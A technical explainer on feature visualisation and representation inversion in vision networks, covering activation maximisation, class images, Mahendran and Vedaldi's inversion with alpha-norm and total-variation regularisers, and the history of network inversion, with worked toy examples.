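# Feature visualisation and representation inversion: synthesising images to see what vision networks encode

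## Reading the inner layers of a vision network

Feature visualisation and representation inversion both synthesise images to study what a trained vision network computes between its input image and its output label. Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly excites a chosen part of the network, so that a person can get an idea of what that part responds to. Inversion starts with a real photograph, records the numbers that one layer computes for it, and searches for other images that produce the same or nearly the same numbers. The layer has lost information about whatever differs between those images and the photograph, and has probably kept some information about whatever they all share with it.

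Training changes millions of weights, the adjustable numbers in a vision network's calculations, until the network can sort photographs into categories. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. No engineer decides what any number inside the network should stand for, so researchers need methods such as feature visualisation and representation inversion to find out afterwards.

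### From pixels to codes

Most of the work on both methods concerns convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the standard sequence of operations in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, and the sizes given here are from their network. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small block of learned weights, here 7 by 7 pixels by 3 colours. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it and adds up the products to get a single number. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. Next it sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU operation) and keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood (max pooling), so that small shifts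 of the image matter less. Finally, it evens out the contrast between the results of different filters. Each filter produces a grid of 55 by 55 numbers.

That grid is called a channel, and it holds the outputs of one filter at all positions in the image. Each number in it is a unit, and the unit's value for a particular image is its activation. Researchers also call a whole channel a unit, since the same weights produce every number in it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguish the two senses by writing layer[x, y, z] for the unit at position (x, y) in channel z and layer[:, :, z] for the whole channel. All the activations of one layer for one image make up that layer's code, or representation, of the image.

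The second layer processes the 96 channels as the first layer processed the three colours, and so on upwards. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the code after the first layer has some 290,000 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image. By the fifth layer it has shrunk to 256 channels of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The remaining layers are "fully connected", meaning that each unit takes input from every number in the layer below, and the last layer gives one score per category.

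A unit in an early layer depends on only a small part of the image, called its receptive field. If units in one layer have receptive fields r pixels wide and sit s pixels apart, then a unit in the next layer that takes in a window k units wide has a receptive field r + (k − 1)s pixels wide. In AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition and became the standard test subject, the first filters are 11 pixels wide and sit 4 pixels apart. Pooling over windows 3 units wide widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels and doubles the spacing to 8. The second layer's filters are 5 units wide, so their receptive fields are 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. Mahendran and Vedaldi list the figures for the whole network in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) and its extended version, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016).

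| AlexNet layer | Channels | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing of units (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 | 11 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 | 51 | 8 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 | 99 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 | 131 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 | 163 | 16 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 355 | 32 |
| Fully connected 3 (class scores) | 1,000 | 355 | 32 |

Some of these figures exceed the input image's width of 227 pixels because the network pads its grids with a border of blank values. The figures are also upper limits. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image from a central block of 5 by 5 positions in each convolutional layer, the reconstructed area was sometimes much smaller than the calculated maximum.

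A vision transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel-square image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. Each later layer first mixes information between tokens in a step called attention, which adds to each token a weighted combination of all the tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. The layer then passes each token separately through a small fully connected network. The terms used for convolutional networks apply only loosely here. A layer's code is its full set of tokens, a unit is one entry in one token, and the closest equivalent to a channel is the same entry across all tokens. The receptive field is a much less useful concept,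 because after one attention step every token can depend on every pixel.

### Why only the first layer's weights make pictures

Researchers can inspect the first layer by looking at its weights. A filter with three weights at each position, for red, green and blue, has the format of a small colour image, and researchers often print it as one. This image also shows what excites the unit most. Before the ReLU, the activation of a first-layer unit is w · x plus a constant, where w is the filter and x is the patch of image beneath it. Among all patches of a fixed overall strength ‖x‖ = ρ, the one with the highest activation is x = ρw/‖w‖, which is the filter itself at a different contrast. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues rely on this fact in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). First-layer filters often look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits, and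 like edges in networks trained on natural photographs.

Weights in deeper layers cannot be shown directly as colour images, because a filter that takes in 96 channels has 96 weights at each position and a pixel has only three colour values. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gets round this by compressing the input channels to three with a matrix factorisation and showing the result in colour. The images show orderly spatial patterns, which are a useful sign that the units have learned something. But the colours do not represent anything familiar to a viewer. A first-layer weight multiplies an amount of red, green or blue, whereas a fifth-layer weight multiplies the activation of a fourth-layer channel, and its size means little to anyone who does not already know what that channel responds to.

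One way to estimate what a second-layer unit detects is to add up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the weight connecting it to that unit. Honglak Lee and colleagues did this in 2008 and obtained plausible corner detectors. Erhan and colleagues object that nobody knows how many filters to include in the sum, and that it skips the non-linear steps between layers. An example in *Visualizing Weights* supports their criticism. InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, contains boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever is on the left. Fine-texture units two layers below excite a boundary detector in some arrangements and inhibit it in others. These effects cancel when the weights are multiplied through the layers, so the sum wrongly suggests that fine texture has no influence on the boundary detector.

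### Dataset examples

The simplest alternative to synthesis is to run a large collection of real images through the network, record a unit's activation for each, and display the images that activate it most strongly. These images are called the unit's dataset examples. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare this method to neuroscience experiments of the 1950s, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest examples per channel, cropped to the relevant patch, and nine has remained a common number.

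Dataset examples have the advantage of being real, and they can show what excites a unit weakly or moderately, whereas a synthetic image usually shows a single extreme. But they can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit's best images all show a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar case in their fifth layer, where one channel's nine patches seemed to have little in common until further analysis traced the activations to the grass in the background. The nine best images may also show only one of several quite different things that excite the unit, and the dataset may not contain the image that would resolve the ambiguity. Olah and colleagues similarly note that a real photograph contains both what caused the unit to respond and whatever usually accompanies that cause. An image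 synthesised from scratch should contain far fewer of these accompanying features.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Building such an image requires knowing how each pixel affects the activation, and backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, can compute this. In training, it starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule efficiently, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. The same backward pass can start from any number inside the network, such as an output score or the activation of a unit in a middle layer, and continue down to the pixels. This produces the gradient of that number with respect to the image, which has one value for each colour of each pixel, giving the direction and strength of its effect.

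A network with two layers shows what the gradient contains. Suppose that a second-layer unit has the activation

a(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x),

where the wⱼ are first-layer filters and the vⱼ are the second layer's weights. Its gradient with respect to the image x is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over those filters j for which wⱼ · x is positive. This is a sum of filters of the kind that Lee and colleagues used, but it includes only the filters that are active for the present image. Change the image enough and a different set becomes active, so the gradient changes too. That is why no fixed picture can stand for the unit's weights, and why a search has to recompute the gradient as it goes.

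The search itself is short to describe. Start from an image of random noise, compute the activation, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the image slightly in that direction:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a/∂xₜ,

where ε is a small step size. Repeat this some hundreds of times. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, describe the procedure as training with the roles exchanged, since the weights stay fixed and the image changes. (They also took the gradient just once, at a real photograph, and displayed its size at each pixel; that is an early attribution map.)

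Feature visualisation and inversion use different quantities in this loop. To find what excites a unit, feature visualisation searches for an image x that gives the unit a high activation a(x). This search is called activation maximisation, and Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009. Inversion examines what a layer's code retains of a given photograph. If Φ(x) is the code that the layer computes for image x, and Φ₀ is the code of the photograph, the loop reduces the squared distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖². Mahendran and Vedaldi built their inversion method on this objective.

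Any image whose code is exactly Φ₀ is a pre-image of that code, and there are usually many. AlexNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers and its last code has 1,000, so many different images must share nearly the same code. Some of that loss is useful, because a network that names animals ought to give a heron much the same code in morning and evening light. A change to the image that leaves the code the same is an invariance of the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi observe that either search technically requires only that one can compute the derivatives, which is possible for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

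### Network inversion before deep learning

The idea of running a network backwards dates from 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their well-known account of backpropagation. That year, Williams also published a short paper on using the algorithm to find a network's input, *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986). The paper starts from a symmetry between a network's input, weights and output: given any two, one can solve for the third. Running the network forwards gives the output, and training gives the weights. To find the input, one holds the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to adjust the input.

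Williams demonstrated the method on a toy version of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech. It took in three characters and gave the sound of the middle one, and he trained it on seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. Then he fixed the weights, specified a sound and had the algorithm find the spelling. It spelled the vowel sound of "car" as a when the outer letters were set to c and r, and as o when they were set to c and n, as in "con". When he supplied the sounds of a word one at a time, the vowel's spelling was ambiguous at first, but in every case the right letter became the clear favourite once he supplied the next consonant. Williams also recognised that the problem is underdetermined, which has remained a difficulty for the method. One must either impose several requirements at once or settle for the solution nearest to some starting point.

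Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the same algorithm and proposed it as a tool for examining networks. They too report that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search starts. Linden (1992), in *Re: Network Inversion*, a newsgroup post on the history of the subject, credits Williams with the first publication and mentions his own experiments with Kindermann on handwritten digits, which brought the method to images. He also describes using inversion to generate counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes, which a person could then label and add to the training set. A decade after Williams's paper, choosing among solutions was still the main problem. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, note that a given output generally has infinitely many inversions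 and that gradient descent returns a more or less random one. Their method lets the user specify which one to find, such as the inversion nearest a chosen reference point.

Mahendran and Vedaldi trace their method to this literature, dating the use of pre-images on neural networks to "at least" Linden and Kindermann, although Williams was three years earlier. Apart from the size of the networks, they say, their method differs in using a natural-image prior, an assumption about what real images look like, which the early methods lacked. Williams didn't need one because he kept only the highest-valued letter at each position, which turned any search result into a string of letters. Photographs have no equivalent of an alphabet to correct the result, and a search over 154,587 pixel values has far more ways to match a code with an image that looks nothing like a photograph.

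## Activation maximisation: finding the image that most excites a unit

Activation maximisation came out of research on networks trained without labels. From 2006 onwards, researchers could build networks of several layers by training each layer in turn to model the output of the layer below. They judged the results mostly by measuring error rates and displaying the first layer's filters. Erhan and colleagues wanted to know what the second and third layers had learned. Hidden units in these networks have no category names, so the group looked for a way to show, as an input image, what any given unit computes.

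### The objective and the search

Write h_ij(x) for the activation of unit i in layer j when the input is x. Erhan and colleagues look for

x* = arg max h_ij(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values and ρ is a fixed number. By "activation" they mean the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus its constant term, before the sigmoid function squashes that sum into the range from 0 to 1.

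The norm must be fixed because contrast alone can raise an activation. Doubling the contrast of a pattern that excites a first-layer unit doubles w · x, so an unrestricted search would keep raising the contrast. With the norm fixed, the search can increase the activation only by changing the pattern. Picking the training image with the highest activation is the same kind of maximisation over a much smaller set of candidates, but Erhan and colleagues see no need to restrict the search to training images.

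They start by drawing each pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After each gradient step, they rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They repeat this until the activation has almost stopped rising; the other usual stopping rule is a cap on the number of steps. One step size worked for all the units of a layer. Rescaling controls only the overall strength of the image, so individual pixels can end up below 0 or above 1, outside the range of any real digit image. When the researchers forced the pixels to stay within this range, the pictures got worse, and they decided that a picture meant to work like a filter need not be a valid input.

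Maximising a deep unit's activation over the pixels is a non-convex optimisation problem, so gradient ascent can guarantee only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. Different starting points may lead to different maxima. When they do, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all.

### A unit with two maxima

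A unit small enough to work out by hand shows how much hangs on that choice. Its input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) of length 1, and its activation is

h(x) = max(0, x₁) + 0.8 max(0, −x₁).

One can think of x₁ as the contrast across an edge, positive when the left side is lighter and negative when the right side is. The unit does not respond to x₂, but it responds to both kinds of edge, slightly more strongly when the left side is lighter.

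The permitted inputs form a circle. On the right half, h equals x₁ and peaks at 1 at the point (1, 0). On the left half, h equals 0.8|x₁| and peaks at 0.8 at the point (−1, 0). Gradient ascent never moves from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), because every path between them along the circle passes through (0, 1) or (0, −1), where the activation is zero.

Two nearly identical starting points can lead the search to opposite images. With a step size of 0.5, a search starts at (0.1, 0.995), where the gradient is (1, 0). The first step leads to (0.6, 0.995), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.52, 0.86). Over the next three rounds x₁ rises to 0.76, 0.89 and 0.95, and it continues towards 1. If the search starts at (−0.1, 0.995), the gradient is (−0.8, 0), the first step leads to (−0.5, 0.995), and rescaling gives (−0.45, 0.89). The activation then climbs from its initial 0.08 through 0.36, 0.55 and 0.67 towards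 0.8 as x₁ approaches −1.

Averaging these two results gives (0, 0), a blank image. Keeping only the result with the highest activation gives (1, 0) and misses the other maximum, unless every start falls on the left half, which has a 1 in 512 chance with nine starts in random directions. We have to display all the results to see that the unit responds to both kinds of edge. Even that would fail with the starting rule Erhan and colleagues used. Their starting pixels are never negative, so every search on this unit would end at (1, 0).

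### Sampling with one unit held on

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other ways of visualising a unit. One works only for deep belief networks, which can generate images as well as process them. A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has two layers of on-off units, with connections between the layers but none within a layer, so given the states of one layer, one can randomly sample the whole other layer at once. Going back and forth in this way is called Gibbs sampling, and after enough rounds it produces states with the probabilities that the machine has learned. To generate an image, one runs Gibbs sampling between the top two layers of the network and then makes a single pass down to the pixels.

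In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh sampled images from their network to see what it had learned about handwritten digits. When they held the label unit for "4" on during sampling, the network produced a variety of fours. Erhan and colleagues did the same with a hidden unit, fixing unit i of layer j at 1, running Gibbs sampling between layers j − 1 and j, and passing the result down to the pixels. The images are samples from p(x | h_ij = 1), the network's distribution over images given that the unit is on, and averaging them gives a single picture of the unit.

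The only setting to choose is the number of samples. But the method depends on the sampling moving freely among different kinds of image, and it does not always do so. According to the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, which accompanies the 2006 paper, even 300 rounds of sampling are sometimes too few for the digit network to settle on the right class.

The average sample and the maximising image coincide under one condition, and the derivation takes two steps. Suppose first that p(x | h_ij = 1) is concentrated almost entirely at one image x⁺. The average of the samples is then x⁺. Next, the probability that the unit is on rises with its activation, so activation maximisation amounts (approximately, in a deep network) to finding the x with the highest p(h_ij = 1 | x). By Bayes' rule,

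p(h_ij = 1 | x) = p(x | h_ij = 1) p(h_ij = 1) / p(x).

Under the assumption, the right-hand side is zero everywhere except at x⁺, so x⁺ is also the maximising image. Erhan and colleagues add that the two images should still be very similar if p(x | h_ij = 1) is merely much more concentrated than p(x).

When p(x) varies between images, activation maximisation and sampling with the unit held on can favour different images, because only activation maximisation divides by p(x). Take a unit that is on for a fifth of all images. Let image A be a common digit with p(x) = 0.01 and p(x | h_ij = 1) = 0.02, and let image B be an odd fragment with p(x) = 0.0005 and p(x | h_ij = 1) = 0.002. Sampling with the unit held on produces A ten times as often as B. But the unit is on with probability 0.02 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 0.4 when the network sees A, and 0.002 × 0.2 / 0.0005 = 0.8 when it sees B. Activation maximisation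 therefore favours B, since it ranks images by how strongly they activate the unit, regardless of how common they are. This fits what Erhan and colleagues observed: their samples looked like training examples, whereas the maximising images looked more like parts of images. They thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, because every sampled image also reflects all the other units that helped generate it.

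### Adding up the previous layer's filters

The other comparison method draws a unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, had used it to draw 200 second-layer units from a two-layer network trained on 14-by-14-pixel patches of natural images. Most of the second-layer weights were close to zero and only a few were large, so a handful of filters accounted for most of a unit's input. Erhan and colleagues could not be sure that this held for their own networks, and they used the 100 most strongly connected filters per unit, a number they chose by eye.

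Their derivation of how the sum relates to activation maximisation uses the same kind of two-layer unit as before, with the sigmoid function s in place of the ReLU: h(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ s(wⱼ · x). Writing sⱼ for s(wⱼ · x), its gradient is

∂h/∂x = Σⱼ vⱼ sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) wⱼ.

This is the weighted sum of filters with an extra factor sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) in each term. The factor is 0.25 when a first-layer unit's output is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the unit saturates, with its output near 0 or 1. Erhan and colleagues argue that, as long as no first-layer unit saturates, the gradient points roughly in the direction of Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ, and that one can approximate this sum by its largest terms. The two directions can still differ considerably, because the factor has already dropped to 0.09 for a unit whose output is 0.9.

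So the sum of filters approximates the direction of a step taken while the first layer is still in its middle range, but the two methods can give different results once some units saturate. The toy unit has the same structure, with filters (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and weights 1 and 0.8. Its weighted sum is (0.2, 0), which points towards the stronger maximum but is much smaller, and does not reveal the weaker one.

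### The experiments of 2009

Erhan and colleagues trained a deep belief network with three hidden layers and a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which every layer learns to restore its input from a randomly corrupted copy. They trained both models separately on two sets of images. The first set had 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, which were made by randomly stretching and bending digits from the standard MNIST collection. The second had 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. The autoencoder has no sampling procedure like that of a deep belief network, so they could not compare the two models by sampling, but they could with activation maximisation.

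"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" searched for each unit's preferred image from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. In the third layer of the networks trained on digits, some of the images looked like pseudo-digits. For networks trained on natural patches, the images showed corner detectors in the autoencoder's second and third layers, and edges and gratings in the deep belief network's second layer. The deep belief network's first-layer filters lacked the clean, localised look of edge detectors, and a researcher who had seen only those filters might have discarded the network.

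Erhan and colleagues were most surprised that searches from different starting points agreed. Most of the nine searches for a third-layer unit ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, although nothing in the mathematics of a three-layer network requires this. They wrote that either they had been lucky every time or the units they studied tended to have a single dominant peak.

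This agreement deserves somewhat less weight because the nine starts, whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1, resemble one another more than random directions would. Two such images of 784 pixels typically form an angle of about 41 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space of that size are nearly at right angles. The searches therefore explored one region of the input space, and all nine could have missed a second maximum on the far side, like the one at (−1, 0). Agreement was not inevitable, though, because the same procedure found separate maxima on larger images.

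Erhan and colleagues also tested whether the patterns were specific to their units. They fed the best pattern for each unit back into the network and recorded the response of every unit, which gives a square table with patterns as rows and units as columns. They normalised each column to cancel the effect of units that respond to almost everything. The largest values lay on the diagonal, so most patterns excited mainly the unit they were made for. This is good evidence that the search had not produced nine versions of one pattern that excites the whole layer, but weaker evidence that each unit is selective, because the normalisation hides the units that are not.

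Erhan and colleagues compared the methods by eye because they had no objective measure. On the second layer of the deep belief networks, all three methods often found related features. The sums of filters seemed to contain only parts of what activation maximisation found, and their patterns were less sharp. The samples for a unit trained on natural patches were mostly variations on one pattern. For digits, they fell into one or two groups, and the average of two groups looked like two digits printed on top of each other. Erhan and colleagues considered the methods complementary, because activation maximisation shows a feature but leaves the viewer to work out which examples would contain it, while sampling gives examples from which the viewer has to work out the shared feature.

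When natural image patches grew from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer converged on a single maximum. Samples generated with a unit held on also split into many groups, and their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the methods had worked earlier because digits and the smaller patches were simple enough, and that it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-level unit as images grew. They placed some hope in convolutional networks.

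Later work on a convolutional network confirmed that the starting image affects the result. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, grouped the training photographs of a category by their codes, averaged 15 similar photographs from each group, and started one search from each average. For the unit that scores "bell pepper", one start produced a single red pepper and another produced green peppers on the plant. Random starts had not revealed such differences, so similar images from random starts are poor evidence that a unit responds to only one kind of thing.

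Keeping the restart with the highest activation also has problems. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, to find the stimulus that most excites the model's version of a face-selective brain area. Several restarts produced face-like images, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper therefore recommends inspecting the images from several restarts and choosing a representative one. This is reasonable for an area already known to respond to faces. For a unit that nobody understands yet, the most recognisable image may be the one that best fits the viewer's expectations, so it is safer to show the whole set.

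### From hidden units to class images

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, extended the method to images of 200 by 200 pixels. They trained a network with a billion weights on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then used a separate labelled test set, in which 13,026 of 37,000 images were faces, to find a unit that responded to faces. The best unit told faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, against 64.8% for always answering "no face". They then maximised that unit's output over images of norm 1, and the result was recognisably a face. Because the numerical search can get stuck in a local optimum, they also looked at the 48 test images that excited the unit most as a check. They trace the idea of computing an optimal stimulus numerically to a 2005 paper by Berkes and Wiskott, published four years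 before Erhan and colleagues presented activation maximisation as new.

In a network trained with labels, nobody has to hunt for the right unit. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has one unit per category, and Simonyan and colleagues maximised those. Their network was similar to AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million photographs, and the correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 17.7% of the validation images. If S_c(I) is the network's score for category c on image I, they looked for

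arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty on the sum of squared pixel values, known as an L2 penalty. They called the result a class model visualisation, or in plainer words a class image. It belongs to the category as a whole and not to any particular photograph, unlike the saliency maps in the same paper.

The penalty replaces the fixed norm of 2009, and the two are closely related. Take the image that maximises the penalised objective. If another image of the same norm had a higher score, it would have the same penalty and so a higher total, which is a contradiction. The penalised solution is therefore also the best image of its own norm, and λ decides what that norm is. For a purely linear score w · I + b, the solution is w/(2λ), the filter itself again. In a gradient search with step size ε, the penalty takes the form of a slight fading of the image at every step:

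I ← (1 − 2ελ) I + ε ∂S_c/∂I.

The network was trained on images with the average photograph subtracted, so an all-zero image represents that average. Simonyan and colleagues started their search from the zero image and added the average photograph back at the end. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the penalty as a simple natural-image prior, a Gaussian distribution centred on the average photograph. This prior is very weak because shuffling an image's pixels leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so a photograph of a dog and a scrambled version of it receive the same penalty. Later regularisers are designed to distinguish the two.

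The class images did not look like photographs, but at least some categories were recognisable, which was new for ImageNet classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues point out that a single image captures several aspects of a category's appearance. The ostrich image, for instance, has several heads without bodies. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which mixes changes that strengthen an ostrich already in the image with changes that begin another one elsewhere, since both raise the ostrich score. Starting from the zero image gives the same picture every time, so it provides no check of the kind that Erhan and colleagues got from nine random starts.

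### Why they maximised the score before the softmax

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ), where the sum runs over all the categories. A search can raise the probability of "ostrich" by lowering the scores of other categories, so Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score S_c instead.

Suppose only two categories matter, ostrich and one rival, and both have a score of 5, so each has a probability of 50%. Raising the ostrich score to 8 brings the ostrich probability to about 95%. Lowering the rival's score to 2 instead has the same effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An image made in the second way may not look any more like an ostrich. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and reported that the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation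 of this problem.

The failure has another possible explanation. The gradient of the softmax probability is

∂P_c/∂I = P_c (∂S_c/∂I − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂I).

At the start of a search over 1,000 categories, P_c is around 0.001, so the factor in front makes the gradient about a thousand times smaller and the search may barely progress. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this kind of numerical problem, rather than the presence of the other categories, may have spoiled the early results. Maximising the logarithm of the probability would separate the two explanations. Its gradient is the expression in brackets without the factor P_c, so the numerical problem disappears while the other categories still affect the search.

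Results from maximising the logarithm of the probability conflict. Nguyen and colleagues report that it works well, but their system also used a strong learned model of what photographs look like, which could have prevented the bad images by itself. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent reformulation was no better than maximising the raw scores. It remains unclear why maximising the probability fails, but the advice to maximise the score before the softmax has held. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still do this for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using a fixed 1,000 steps instead of a stopping test. They repeat the 2013 argument that a high probability may only mean that the other scores are low.

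Ignoring the other categories also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest and the impala, two similar antelopes that are both ImageNet categories. An image that maximises the hartebeest score is likely to raise the impala score too, sometimes above the hartebeest's. Such an image shows what excites the hartebeest unit, but it may not show how the network tells the two apart. They suggest maximising one score while minimising the other to reveal the difference.

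## Inversion by optimisation: recovering an image from a layer's output

Whereas a class image belongs to a whole category, inversion works from the code of one photograph. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi set this up as a search for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x),

where Φ₀ is the photograph's code. The first term measures how far the code of the candidate image lies from Φ₀. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts it on a similar scale for every layer: it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image whose code is all zeros. The other two terms are regularisers, which depend on the image alone, and λ_α and λ_V set their weights. The constant σ is the average norm of natural images. It allows x itself to have a norm of about 1, which keeps the three terms comparable, while the network still receives pixel values of the size it met in training.

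### Two pixels and one number

Matching the code is not enough to recover the image, as a two-pixel example shows. If a layer computes only the sum of the two pixels, the original image (4, 0), a bright pixel beside a dark one, has the code 4. Every image with x₁ + x₂ = 4 is a pre-image of that code, including (3, 1), (1, 3) and even (6, −2), which no camera could produce.

Gradient descent on (x₁ + x₂ − 4)² always changes both pixels by the same amount, because they affect the sum equally, so the difference between them stays the same. A search from (1, 0) ends at (2.5, 1.5), and a search from (0, 3) ends at (0.5, 3.5). Both results have exactly the right code, and they differ only because the searches started from different points.

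Adding a smoothness penalty, λ(x₂ − x₁)², makes the search return (2, 2) from any start and for any positive λ, because the total loss reaches zero only if the pixels sum to 4 and are equal. This even grey image matches the code perfectly, but the layer's output determined only its total brightness. The smoothness prior determined how that brightness was divided between the pixels, so the result doesn't show that the layer encodes an even grey.

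In real networks too, according to Shu (2026) in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, a whole class of images matches a given code, and the starting point, regulariser and search path determine which one the search finds. In Shu's test, searches from three random starts matched the target code about equally well, but the resulting images only weakly resembled the original photograph. Shu proposes replacing the search with a single pass that traces the code back through the network, using derivatives taken at the original photograph. This removes the dependence on random starts, but because it needs the photograph, it cannot show how much of the photograph one could recover from the code alone.

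### Keeping the pixels in range

The first regulariser, the alpha-norm, is R_α(x) = Σ|xᵢ|^α, where the xᵢ are the pixel values after subtracting the mean. Mahendran and Vedaldi use α = 6. A pixel at half the natural limit contributes a 64th as much as a pixel at the limit, while a pixel at twice the limit contributes 64 times as much. So the penalty has little effect within the normal range and grows steeply beyond it. The L2 penalty used for the first class images is less selective, because a pixel at half the limit still contributes a quarter as much as one at the limit.

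Like the L2 penalty, the alpha-norm cannot tell a photograph from a scrambled copy. The second regulariser can.

### Total variation, spikes and blur

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For an image with the value x_ij in row i and column j,

R_V(x) = Σ [(x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²]^(β/2).

Scrambling a photograph greatly increases this sum because it puts unrelated pixels side by side. The exponent β sets how heavily the penalty weights sharp changes relative to gradual ones.

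Suppose brightness has to rise by 1 along a row of pixels, either in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With β = 1 the penalty is 1 either way, because only the total change matters. With β = 2 the penalty for the jump is still 1, but for the ten steps it is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A search with β = 2 can therefore greatly reduce the penalty by softening an edge, which makes the picture look washed out.

With β = 1 edges can stay sharp, but isolated spikes appear. Strides and pooling mean that a network samples its grids at spaced positions, and the code may constrain the image strongly at those positions and weakly in between. Suppose a code requires one pixel to be brighter than a flat background by 1 and is indifferent to the pixels around it. The formula gives these costs for two ways of doing that:

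| Picture | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one pixel is brighter | 3.41 | 4.00 |
| Its four neighbours are also brighter, by 0.25 | 4.70 | 3.00 |

With β = 1, the lone bright pixel has a lower penalty, because the penalty depends on the height of a change times the length of its boundary, and a single pixel has the shortest boundary. With β = 2, spreading the change out lowers the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that exponents below 1 fit the statistics of natural photographs better but make the spikes worse. They used β = 2 and accepted the blur. In their 2016 paper, they found that β = 1.5 also removes the spikes.

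### The search

The search starts from random noise, so that the code is its only information about the photograph. It then follows the gradient downhill with momentum, a standard technique from network training. Writing E(x) for the whole objective, each round computes

μₜ₊₁ = 0.9 μₜ − η ∇E(xₜ), xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + μₜ₊₁.

The step μ is a running total of recent gradients, in which each gradient's contribution shrinks by a tenth per round. Steps grow to ten times the size of a plain gradient step if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and shrink to about half the size of a plain step if it reverses every round. The search therefore moves quickly along long, gentle slopes and bounces less between steep walls. After a few hundred rounds, Mahendran and Vedaldi cut the step size η tenfold and continue until the image settles.

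Like activation maximisation, this search can get stuck at a local optimum. However, the lowest possible code distance is known in advance, whereas a unit's highest possible activation is not. The photograph itself has a code distance of exactly zero, so the distance a search reaches always shows how close it has come to a perfect match.

### Inverting HOG and SIFT

Before convolutional networks became dominant, most vision systems relied on hand-designed image representations, the best known being SIFT and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients). Both divide the image into small cells, measure the strength of edges in several directions within each cell, and normalise the result to reduce the effect of overall contrast. Researchers had inverted both before 2014.

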